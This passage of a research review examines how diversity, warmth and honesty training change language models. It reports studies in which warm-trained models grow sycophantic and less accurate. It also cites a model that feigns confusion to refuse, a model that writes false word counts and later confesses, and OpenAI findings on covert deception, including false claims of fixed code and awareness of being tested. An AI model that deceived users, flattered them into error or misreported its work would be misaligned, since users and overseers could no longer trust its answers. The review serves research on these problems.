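For stories, the automatic diversity score rose by more than half, but the human diversity rating rose only from 2.74 to 3.06, and quality fell by almost three points. A version in which the model reasons first raised the automatic score for stories to 38.2 with a smaller loss of quality, and improved both diversity and quality for poems. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

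It isn't clear how much the probabilities themselves contribute. In the human ratings, asking for a plain list worked almost as well as asking for one with probabilities for jokes, but made hardly any difference for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared similar prompts on simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, a plain request covered 89.8% of the possibilities and a version with probabilities covered 84.3%. For the small Llama model, the version with probabilities did slightly better. A writer could reasonably start by asking for a plain list and add probabilities if the stories still look alike.

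Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the prompt recovers what the model learned in pretraining. They asked GPT-4.1 to name US states with a probability for each, and compared these probabilities with how often each state appeared as an answer in a collection of about 900 million web documents. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the stated probabilities scored 0.14, while answers from repeatedly asking for a single state scored 0.54. Naming states is a very simple task, but the result suggests the model still has a fairly accurate record of what is common and what is rare.

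*Verbalized Sampling* also includes a safety test, its most important result for the dispute over safety training. Six models received 353 harmful requests. They refused 98.2% when asked for one answer, 97.2% when asked for a list, and 97.5% when asked for answers with probabilities. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The same safety-trained models could therefore write more varied fiction and still refuse almost every harmful request, so at least part of the loss in variety is not necessary for safety. However, users can push the method further by asking only for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 0.001, and the published refusal rates do not cover that version.

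### Rewarding unusual answers

Developers who want variety by default, without special prompts, have to change the training. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a small adjustment to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. They set a threshold for good answers. Above it, they take the good answer that the starting model finds most likely, *z*, and reward every other good answer as follows:

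$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \big(\log p(z) - \log p(y)\big)$$

Rarer answers get a larger bonus. In the earlier formula, this sets α to −β, so the power of *p* is 0 and all the good answers become equally likely. Each of the three violin openings would have a probability of one third.

The gains were smaller in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real chat requests and tested it on creative questions. After training with GRPO, a standard method, the model gave an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.62 after training with the better version of their own method. Quality, scored by a reward model not used in training, was also higher with their method, at 1.60 compared with 1.32. But diversity of meaning was 0.193 with both methods, below the starting model's 0.220. They report no safety scores for this experiment.

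Diverse Preference Optimization changes how preference pairs are chosen but not the reward. For each prompt, Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of answers and score them with a reward model. They then pair the most unusual of the high-scoring answers with the most common of the low-scoring ones, whereas ordinary preference training would pair the best answer with the worst. Training therefore favors answers that are both good and rare. A setting, ρ, controls how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as good.

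The method had a large effect when the models invented people. Lanchantin and colleagues divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs. The average was 24% for the original Llama model and 54% after their training, but 8.5% after ordinary DPO on the model's own latest answers. Quality scores hardly differed. GPT-4o scored 1.2% on the same diversity measure.

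The headline result for stories, a 74.6% gain in diversity over ordinary DPO with a 6.4% loss of quality, comes from a task in which the model listed five words that could be used in a story with a given title. The researchers then gave each list to the original Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from it. With the same setting of ρ, these stories contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's lists, and their quality was about 2% lower. The most extreme setting raised the gain to 30% and the loss to almost 7%.

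The stories therefore benefited much less than the word lists, and the newly trained model didn't write them. A reward model also scored their quality. If it favors familiar text, as the raters do, it will give unusual stories lower scores partly because they are unusual, and the true loss of quality may be smaller. Lanchantin and colleagues report no safety results alongside these figures.

Other methods apply the same idea. Song's survey includes creative preference optimisation (Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2025), which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness, and a method by Chung and colleagues (2025) that gives extra weight to unique answers. Rewarding surprise directly might make Olmo's fiction more surprising, but a model could also earn the reward with twists that make no sense. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a way to train one model to write in several numbered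 modes, each of which produces a different range of good answers.

### Changing what the model imitates

Methods that correct the reward may come too late if supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the model's writing. Spectrum Tuning (Sorensen and colleagues, 2025), which Song also describes, trains on many different valid answers. This directly addresses the narrow choice of examples suspected in Olmo 3's Think branch. Song gives no figures for the method's gain in diversity or loss of quality, and no safety results for either Spectrum Tuning or creative preference optimisation.

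Literature is another source of better examples. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) fine-tuned models on literary books and had expert writers judge the results. Expert judges are a stronger test of literary quality than a reward model, but a model trained on one novelist's books might write excellent paragraphs and still tell the same story 16 times. Fine-tuning also changes the model's parameters, so a developer would need to test its refusals again before concluding that the improvement had not made the model less safe.

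Developers could also decide in advance how varied the output should be. Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target for how often each of several opposing views should appear. A language model labels the view each answer expresses, and training raises the reward while keeping the mix close to the target. In their tests, this raised the reward on one value and moved the balance of views on another closer to its target. For fiction, a developer might require that a third of stories end unhappily. But the method preserves the usual distribution of answers within each category, so the unhappy endings could still resemble one another.

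The missing safety tests matter most for methods that reward rare answers. A well-trained model usually refuses a dangerous request and rarely complies. If both answers passed the quality threshold in GX-Chen and colleagues' method, the optimal model would be equally likely to refuse or comply. A developer could prevent this by scoring every unsafe answer below the threshold, or by using the method only on creative requests. The second option would still leave a risk from creative requests that are also dangerous, such as one for a thriller scene with working instructions for a bomb.

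## Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

Developers can make a model's writing more varied without making it refuse fewer harmful requests, but making it warmer may reduce its accuracy, which tests of refusal don't detect. People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies, and a model trained to sound warm could learn to do the same. Some of the coldness that users dislike might then be necessary for correct answers.

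### Training five models to sound like a close friend

The main test of this idea is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 and first released as a preprint in 2025. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They sorted the conversations by type, such as factual questions, creative requests and refusals. They then took equal numbers of each type so that the models would not become warm in only one kind of conversation or lose the ability to refuse. This left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers.

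GPT-4o rewrote each answer to sound like a close friend of the user, adding empathy, reassurance and an informal tone. It was told to leave the facts unchanged, but the researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, so the training data may contain some factual errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o itself, Meta's Llama-8B and Llama-70B, Mistral-Small and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after its second pass. Human raters agreed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

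The models answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine in their own words. The medical questions were exam questions reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers, and on a sample its marks matched one human marker's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

Training for warmth raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, after allowing for differences between models and subjects. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, so the average relative increase was about 60%. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the study, gives an example. Most models' answers will be that coughing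 does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm model's answer might be that it is "an interesting response" and sometimes brings relief.

### From 7 points to a headline of 10 to 30

In the abstract, errors rise by 10 to 30 points, well above the average rise of 7.43 points. The larger figures come from particular models, and often from questions with personal details added.

Ibrahim and colleagues added to each question a sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the model or how much depended on the answer. The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. In other versions, where the user stated a false belief, warm training raised errors by 11 points. The warm models were therefore also more sycophantic, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in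 2025.

These figures are averages over five very different models. Ibrahim and colleagues report the results for each model separately in the appendix to their preprint. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost through training for warmth, across all four subjects.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |
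| Llama-70B | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
| Llama-8B | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |

Across all 18 wordings in the study, accuracy fell by 10 points or more in only about a third of the combinations of model and wording, and most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The headline range therefore describes the worse cases. GPT-4o, the only one of the five models that ChatGPT users would have known, lost 2 to 7 points in the table.

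On questions without a false belief, sadness widened the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llama models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. All five models date from 2024, so the losses could be larger or smaller in current assistants.

### Checking for other causes

The shorter length of warm answers explains little of the rise in errors. Warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877, which left less room for the correct fact, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

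A developer who checked only standard exams and refusals would have missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and a broad test of knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The largest change was in Llama-70B, whose refusal rate fell from 95.4% to 93.5%.

Training for warmth made both Llama models more willing to answer medical questions. According to the preprint's appendix, Llama-70B's refusals of these questions fell from 633 to 50, out of 14,000 responses, and Llama-8B's fell from 708 to 56. The accuracy figures for medicine leave out refusals, so they would slightly exaggerate the harm from warmth if the original models had refused the questions they would have got wrong.

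To control for the effects of fine-tuning itself, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the direct, unemotional rewrites mentioned earlier. These "cold" models ranged from 3 points less accurate to 13 points more accurate than the originals. The preprint gives detailed results for two of them, shown here as changes in accuracy from the original model.

| Model and question | After warm training | After cold training |
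|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, plain question | −4.76 | +7.14 |
| Llama-70B, sad user with false belief | −10.18 | +4.15 |
| Qwen-32B, plain question | −9.69 | −1.22 |
| Qwen-32B, sad user with false belief | −27.54 | −0.21 |

Qwen-32B's results are more informative than Llama-70B's. Cold training hardly changed Qwen-32B's accuracy, so the choice of conversations and the fine-tuning process are unlikely to explain the 27.54 points it lost after warm training. Cold training improved Llama-70B's accuracy, so the difference between its warm and cold versions combines harm from warmth with a benefit from plain, direct answers.

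In the last check, the researchers did no extra training and instead instructed three models to be warm, using the kind of hidden message developers write to set an assistant's behaviour. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell about 4 points on plain questions and 10 when a sad user stated a false belief. These losses can't come from forgetting, because an instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Llama-70B, however, became 4 points more accurate on plain questions and lost accuracy mainly when angry or sad users stated false beliefs.

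### A control with no change of tone

In an October 2026 reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute the *Nature* study's explanation. They argue that the study needed, for comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with their original wording. Chat conversations often run to many turns, while most tests of knowledge ask a single question, so training on any chat data could make a model worse at the tests, an effect known as distribution shift.

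Shi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the same source with 15,870 conversations, nearly ten times as many as the original, and made three versions of it. The neutral version kept ChatGPT's original answers. The warm version followed the instructions from the *Nature* study. The "adaptive" version used a direct tone for facts and code, a firm one for mistaken users, a professional one for medical, legal or risky subjects, and a warm one for people who wanted support.

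They trained three 8-billion-parameter models on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. The table shows some of Llama's results. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Original | Neutral | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Trivia | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
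| Medical exam questions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Empathy in counselling answers (1–5) | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |

MASK tests whether a model will contradict what it otherwise holds to be true. One prompt, for example, demands a persuasive article about how NASA faked the moon landing. Neutral training lowered Llama's score by 0.16, twice as much as warm training did. If *B*, *N* and *W* are the scores of the original, neutral and warm models, the warm model's loss has two parts:

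$$W - B = (N - B) + (W - N)$$

For Llama, this gives −0.08 = −0.16 + 0.08. The −0.16 is the effect of training on these conversations, and the +0.08 is the effect of rewriting them warmly, which seems to have helped here. But the test has only 125 prompts, so a difference of 0.08 is ten answers.

For the other models, training itself changed this score more than the choice of tone did. DeepSeek's score fell from 0.68 to 0.42 after neutral training and to 0.57 after warm training, while Qwen3's rose from 0.31 to 0.63 and 0.65, respectively.

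Shi and colleagues also tested the three models on the four subjects from the *Nature* study, which gives twelve comparisons. The warm version beat the neutral one in seven, lost in four and tied in one. Its clearest losses were in trivia, where the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each scored 0.04 below the neutral ones. The marking may explain part of these losses, because the trivia test requires an exact match and can penalise a correct answer that is phrased more loosely.

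### Why the two controls disagree

Neither control isolates warmth completely. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold answers, but the cold set was not neutral. GPT-4o produced it by removing the warmth from the warm rewrites and making them concise, which may have taught the models to answer more directly.

The neutral set in the reply has the opposite problem. It doesn't change the tone, but its answers come from an older version of ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o rewrote the warm ones. If the rewriting also made the answers clearer, the warm models would have trained on better answers, which could hide some of the harm from warmth. A better control would have GPT-4o rewrite every answer without changing its tone.

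Shi and colleagues also trained their models on nearly five times as many conversations in total as the *Nature* study did, and at twice the learning rate used for that study's open models. Both choices make forgetting more likely. Small models may also forget more easily, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of their 8-billion-parameter model, the only one whose score fell on the general knowledge test.

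The two papers also used different tests. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, while the models in the *Nature* study had to answer in their own words. Ibrahim and colleagues also found little damage on a multiple-choice exam, so the two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. In the reply's test of sycophancy, the original Llama already agreed with the user 96% of the time, so a warm model had little room to do worse.

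Most importantly, the reply did not test how the models trained on chat data respond to sad users with false beliefs, the situation in which Qwen-32B did worst. Its results make it likely that fine-tuning itself causes some of the accuracy loss in small models, but they do not explain why a larger model lost so much accuracy after warm training and almost none after cold training.

### Training data that match the tests

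If the problem is a mismatch between training and testing, training on data that resemble the tests should fix it. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples from the training portions of relevant datasets, including medical exams, mathematics problems and counselling questions. GPT-4o answered each example twice, once with the same warm instructions used for every example and once in a tone that depended on the subject.

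This largely preserved factual accuracy. After warm training, Llama's scores on trivia, misconceptions and medicine were unchanged, and the other two models' scores changed by at most 0.03. But all three models' honesty scores on MASK still fell.

| Model | Original | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

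There was no neutral version this time, so fine-tuning itself may again explain part of the decline. But the warm version of every model scored below the adaptive version, even though both were trained on the same prompts. This is evidence against the abstract's claim that "Warmth is not the root cause". However, the adaptive training answers also included firm replies to mistaken users, so the adaptive versions may have scored higher partly because of training in honesty, not just because they were less warm.

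The warm models also gained less warmth from this training. Llama's empathy score in counselling rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm training on chat data, and DeepSeek's rose by 0.09, compared with 0.94. Qwen3's fell by 0.39. The warm version did better on other empathy measures, scoring highest of the three in 17 of 18 comparisons. Still, a model may lose less accuracy simply because it gained less warmth.

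Training for adaptive tone on chat conversations raised Llama's honesty to 0.70 but lowered the empathy scores of all three models. With the closely matched data, it raised empathy slightly for Llama and DeepSeek and lowered it for Qwen3. A developer who used this method to make a model more honest might end up with an assistant that users call cold.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether models do worse when users are emotional. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions and tested Llama and DeepSeek before and after training on the matched data. On trivia, the original Llama's score fell by 0.04 and its warm version's by 0.05, so emotion barely widened the gap between them. The original Llama's score fell more on medical reasoning, from 0.43 to 0.29. It sometimes pointed emotional users to crisis services without answering the question, much as models did when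 Miao and colleagues added distress to harmless requests.

Finally, they trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy. A second model judged whether each answer understood the user's feelings, communicated warmly and met unstated needs. The empathy score in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while the trivia score fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and the MASK honesty score from 0.26 to 0.20. Scores on mathematics and misconceptions did not change. This was a single run with no neutral comparison, but it shows that adding empathy with a different training method can also reduce accuracy somewhat.

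### Agreeable characters

Warmth might encourage sycophancy because both belong to the same type of personality. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, April 2026) focuses on agreeableness, a trait that covers trust, concern for others and a dislike of conflict. In the study, 13 small open models played 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model filled in a personality questionnaire about every character, then replied in character to 4,950 prompts in which users gave an opinion and asked for agreement.

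In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The smallest model agreed with everything, whichever character it played. In the largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the more agreeable characters agreed slightly less often. The abstract overstates the strongest effect, giving a difference of 2.33 standard deviations between more and less agreeable characters when the largest in the paper's tables is 1.28.

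Surprisingly, in all nine models, the average character was less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant with no character. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.36 for sycophancy by default and 0.05 on average in character, and almost all of its characters scored below the default. An agreeable personality therefore doesn't have to make an assistant more sycophantic than it already is.

This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because the prompts asked for opinions on ethics, politics and personal choices, which often have no correct answer. A model told to play an agreeable character may also agree with people just because the role requires it. The study shows that models associate a pleasant personality with going along with others, which is one way that training for warmth could lead to errors.

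### Warm answers to disagreeable users

In ordinary chat data, a warm answer usually also gives the user what they asked for, so a model trained on many such answers may learn to do both together. If so, training on different examples might break that association.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (June 2026), Cheung and Yang proposed a way to separate them. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 exchanges from the same ChatGPT collection so that the users became blunt and sceptical, while the assistant stayed warm and tried to calm the conversation. For comparison, they also trained models on ordinary warm rewrites. They tested whether the models complied with harmful requests.

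Ordinary warm training made two of the four models comply with harmful requests more often on one test. The new data reduced compliance on all four, but its advantage over ordinary warm training was statistically clear for only two. In the *Nature* study, by contrast, warm training hardly changed refusals. Cheung and Yang trained for up to five passes at 20 times the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, so warm training may leave refusals intact only when it is fairly light.

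When Cheung and Yang rewrote only the users' messages, making them disagreeable, the models became safer, but two of the four also became colder. When they made the answers warm as well, all four scored warmer than before training, though Llama and Mistral gained less warmth than they did from ordinary warm rewrites.

The evidence that the models stayed warm depends on SocioT, the automatic score described earlier. When Shi and colleagues compared it with human ratings, the more empathetic of two answers scored higher only 31% of the time, often because a short, neutral reply beat it. Cheung and Yang adjusted the score for length, which may reduce this problem, but they did not have people rate the trained models. The main result of the *Nature* study is less vulnerable to this problem because human raters also found its models warmer.

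A warm refusal can also be dishonest. In one of Cheung and Yang's examples, the model responds to a clear request for torture instructions by apologising and saying it isn't sure what the user means. The reply counts as a refusal because their test looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

Cheung and Yang did not repeat the factual tests with false beliefs, and scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. Their approach is therefore a promising way to combine warmth with refusal, but they have not yet shown that it can combine warmth with accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest addressing factual errors in a similar way, by training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give.

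### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Shi and colleagues' experiments with instructions provide the strongest evidence against an intrinsic tradeoff between warmth and accuracy. In one, they told models to put accuracy before tone and to be warm only where it would not mean agreeing with a false claim. With this instruction, Llama's empathy score rose from 3.47 to 3.78 and its MASK honesty score from 0.50 to 0.85. Its scores for trivia, misconceptions and medicine also rose slightly. GPT-4o-mini's empathy score rose from 3.67 to 3.79 and its honesty score from 0.12 to 0.66, but its mathematics score fell by 0.03.

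A little extra warmth can therefore come with more honesty, but larger amounts were harder to combine with accuracy. An instruction that put emotional connection above everything else raised Llama's empathy to 4.69, but lowered its score on misconceptions from 0.74 to 0.68 and on medicine from 0.55 to 0.52. Researchers in these studies tried only a few methods, and none produced a model this warm that was at least as accurate as the original on every test. Ibrahim and colleagues say that other ways of adding warmth may not have the same effect.

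These studies train models to be warmer and measure their accuracy. They don't show the reverse, that safety training, including training for honesty, makes models colder, which is what the complaint about cold assistants claims. An assistant trained not to agree with the grieving woman that she should have called her brother could still correct her either gently or bluntly.

Qwen-32B became colder without becoming more accurate, so warmth and accuracy don't always trade off. To find out whether honesty makes a model colder, researchers need to train it to be more honest and then measure its warmth.

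## Does training for honesty make models colder?

An honest assistant sometimes has to tell people things they would rather not hear, so it can't always be comforting. Training could also make a model colder than honesty requires. Developers train for honesty in several ways, and each could affect tone differently.

### How developers train for honesty

The simplest way to train a model for honesty is to show it examples of an assistant correcting a mistaken user. In the closely matched training data that Shi and colleagues built for their reply to the *Nature* study, 14.6% of the examples were firm answers to prompts that invite agreement. A model trained on such examples also imitates their phrasing, so if every correction is brisk, the model may become brisk even with users who are right.

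Developers can also penalise unfounded agreement. According to Carneiro, in *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford student report, the standard remedy is to have a second model read each answer and to subtract its sycophancy score from the reward. In symbols:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *s* is the sycophancy score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The effect on tone depends on whether the second model distinguishes flattery from kindness. If it gives a high *s* to "I can see how much work you put into this", the trained model will learn to leave that sentence out.

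Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a more targeted approach. Claude gave sycophantic answers in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations containing this kind of pressure, had the model answer each one twice, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's constitution. This teaches a model to contradict people who are upset about a partner or a friend, and they may be especially likely to find this cold.

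Other training rewards a model for admitting errors. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which the model answers as usual and then writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether the answer did what it should have. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the original answer. In one test, the user asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a lively letter with "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even where the count was wrong, and then admitted in its confession that it had missed the target.

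Confessions should affect tone less than the other methods, since the letter can stay as lively as before. But they also help the user less, because the user may believe the false counts if nobody passes on the confession.

OpenAI has also trained models to avoid covert action, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules before acting. The rules forbid strategic deception and require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations and to share its reasoning and intentions. Across more than 180 test environments, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. On prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell by a smaller proportion, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The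 models also became better at recognising tests, which may account for part of the improvement.

One deception in those ordinary conversations is claiming to have fixed a user's code when the model hasn't. An honest model has to admit the failure instead of cheerfully announcing "All done!", and sharing its doubts will make it hedge more. The rules might also make a model worse at role-play. A con man in a story deceives other characters, not the user, but OpenAI's abridged rules have no exception for fiction, so a model that treats doubtful cases as violations might play him less convincingly. OpenAI's announcement gives no scores for tone or role-play, so this remains a guess.

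### Three answers to a weak business plan

Suppose a woman wants to quit her job and spend her savings on a café that sells only soup. Her plan needs 200 customers a day, and she has counted 300 people walking past the site in a day. The table shows three replies an assistant might give, divided into parts.

| Part of the reply | Flattering | Cold | Honest and warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "What a brilliant idea!" | None | "I can see how much this means to you, and counting the passers-by yourself was smart." |
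| Judgment | "This could be huge." | "As it stands, this plan would probably lose your savings." | "As it stands, this plan would probably lose your savings." |
| Reason | "Everybody loves soup." | "Two out of every three people who pass would have to buy something." | "Two out of every three people who pass would have to buy something." |
| Advice | "Follow your dream!" | "Do not sign the lease." | "Please don't sign the lease yet. A weekend market stall would test the soup cheaply, and I can help you cost one." |

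The cold and warm replies give the same judgment and reason, word for word. Their tone differs because of the opening and the advice, which contain nothing false in either reply. The flattering reply is dishonest, but the cold reply is no more honest than the warm one.

The warm opening has two parts that a training penalty could confuse with flattery. "I can see how much this means to you" acknowledges a feeling without judging the plan. "Counting the passers-by yourself was smart" is praise, but she has earned it. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) separate earned praise from flattery by estimating how much praise the situation warrants. The estimate rises with the quality of what the user did, compared with what one would expect from that person. Counting passers-by is good work from a first-time owner and routine for a retail consultant. For each kind of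 praise, the excess is

$$X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

where *P* is the amount of praise in the answer and *W* is the amount warranted.

It is hard for an ordinary model judge to tell excessive praise from deserved praise. The researchers labelled whether praise was excessive and tested how well different scores separated the excessive cases from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own score reached 0.919, while GPT-5.4 as a judge reached 0.700. A developer who relied on a judge like that would sometimes penalise praise that users deserved.

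Even a perfect version of this score could make a model colder if a developer used it alone as a penalty. *X* is never below zero, so an answer with too little praise scores as well as one with exactly the right amount. The model's safest strategy would be never to praise anyone. Also penalizing the model for withholding deserved praise would remove that incentive.

Current models are far from that extreme. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12.0% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude's was 41.9% for moral reasoning and 1.3% for economics.

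### Separating false agreement from praise

A developer could keep warranted praise more easily if praise and false agreement were separate inside the model. In an earlier paper, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple arithmetic and factual questions. For example, a user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model could wrongly agree. If the user gave the right answer instead, the model could correctly agree. In either case, it could add "You are brilliant". The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggested answer, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

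For each behaviour, they calculated the average difference in the model's activations between examples with and without it. They then added this difference, called a direction, to the model's activations, much as Miao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of distress. If one mechanism produced all three behaviours, adding the direction for any one of them should change the other two as well. The table shows how much each direction changed its target behaviour, in percentage points averaged over the model's layers, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

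| Behaviour pushed | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| True agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Each behaviour could be changed largely independently of the others, although changing praise in Llama had a noticeable side effect. In the larger Qwen model, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers (a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 is the same direction) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). The direction for praise stayed separate from both throughout the layers.

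The result also held in longer conversations where users kept insisting on a false belief. When the researchers pushed the larger Qwen model toward false agreement, it gave in about a quarter of a turn earlier, but its praise did not change. There was no natural test of flattery, so the evidence on praise comes mostly from compliments that the researchers inserted into answers. They also counted all exaggerated praise as sycophantic, whether or not the user deserved it.

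These results suggest that developers could train a model to stop agreeing with false claims without making it stop complimenting people. They don't show that ordinary training would do this, because it changes parameters throughout the model and can affect several behaviours at once. Warmth may also come from emotional validation, such as telling the café owner that her hopes make sense, but Vennemeyer and colleagues did not study this.

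### Pushing against sycophancy can remove warmth

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of push to test warmth itself in Llama 2 7B Chat, a model released in 2023. Higher percentages in the table mean more of the trait.

| Change to the model | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Push against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
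| Push toward warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both pushes, ordinary method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both pushes, directions separated | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Pushing the model away from sycophancy cut its warmth by more than half. This is the clearest sign so far that making a model less sycophantic can make it colder. Pushing the model toward warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged, but warmth rose by only 4.5 points, and sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise.

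The last two rows show that part of the loss of warmth depends on the method. The directions for warmth and sycophancy are similar, so moving the model back along one also moves it back along the other. Ogasawara and colleagues changed the coordinates to give each trait its own axis, then set the model's position on each axis separately. At the same level of sycophancy, this reduced the loss from 31.5 points to 18.5.

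The researchers think the remaining loss of warmth comes partly from an inherent link between the traits, but one method's failure to remove the loss is weak evidence for that. They also used other language models to help create the warmth questions. If the warm answers in those questions also tended to agree with the user, some of the measured loss of warmth reflected less agreement with the user.

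Results from steering may not carry over to other models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a 2026 study of how models give in when users push back, failed to find a direction that could be used for steering. It also describes other research in which steering models toward doubtful or scrutinising personalities reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as steering directly against it. Those personality directions were largely independent of the sycophancy direction. There may therefore be several ways to make a model less sycophantic, some of which may reduce its warmth less than others.

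### Why disagreement can seem uncaring

A model could lose perceived warmth even if it showed just as much concern as before. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for conversations that have no correct answer, such as those about moral or personal problems. Its eight items measure three things:

- **Uncritical agreement:** whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and avoided disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
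- **Obsequiousness:** whether it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please or tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** whether it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation.

In the two studies that established and confirmed the scale, 586 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to agree with and flatter the user, and others to challenge the user. Readers also rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it was, including whether it showed genuine concern for the user. The table gives the correlations, with the first study's figure before the second's.

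| Part of the scale | Perceived empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | .34, .34 | −.01, .02 |
| Obsequiousness | .09, −.06 | −.26, −.34 |
| Excitement | .45, .45 | .24, .25 |

Readers trusted flattering chatbots less and did not find them more empathetic, so flattery seems safe to remove. But they saw more empathy in chatbots that agreed, so a model that learns to disagree may seem less caring even if it still expresses concern in the same way.

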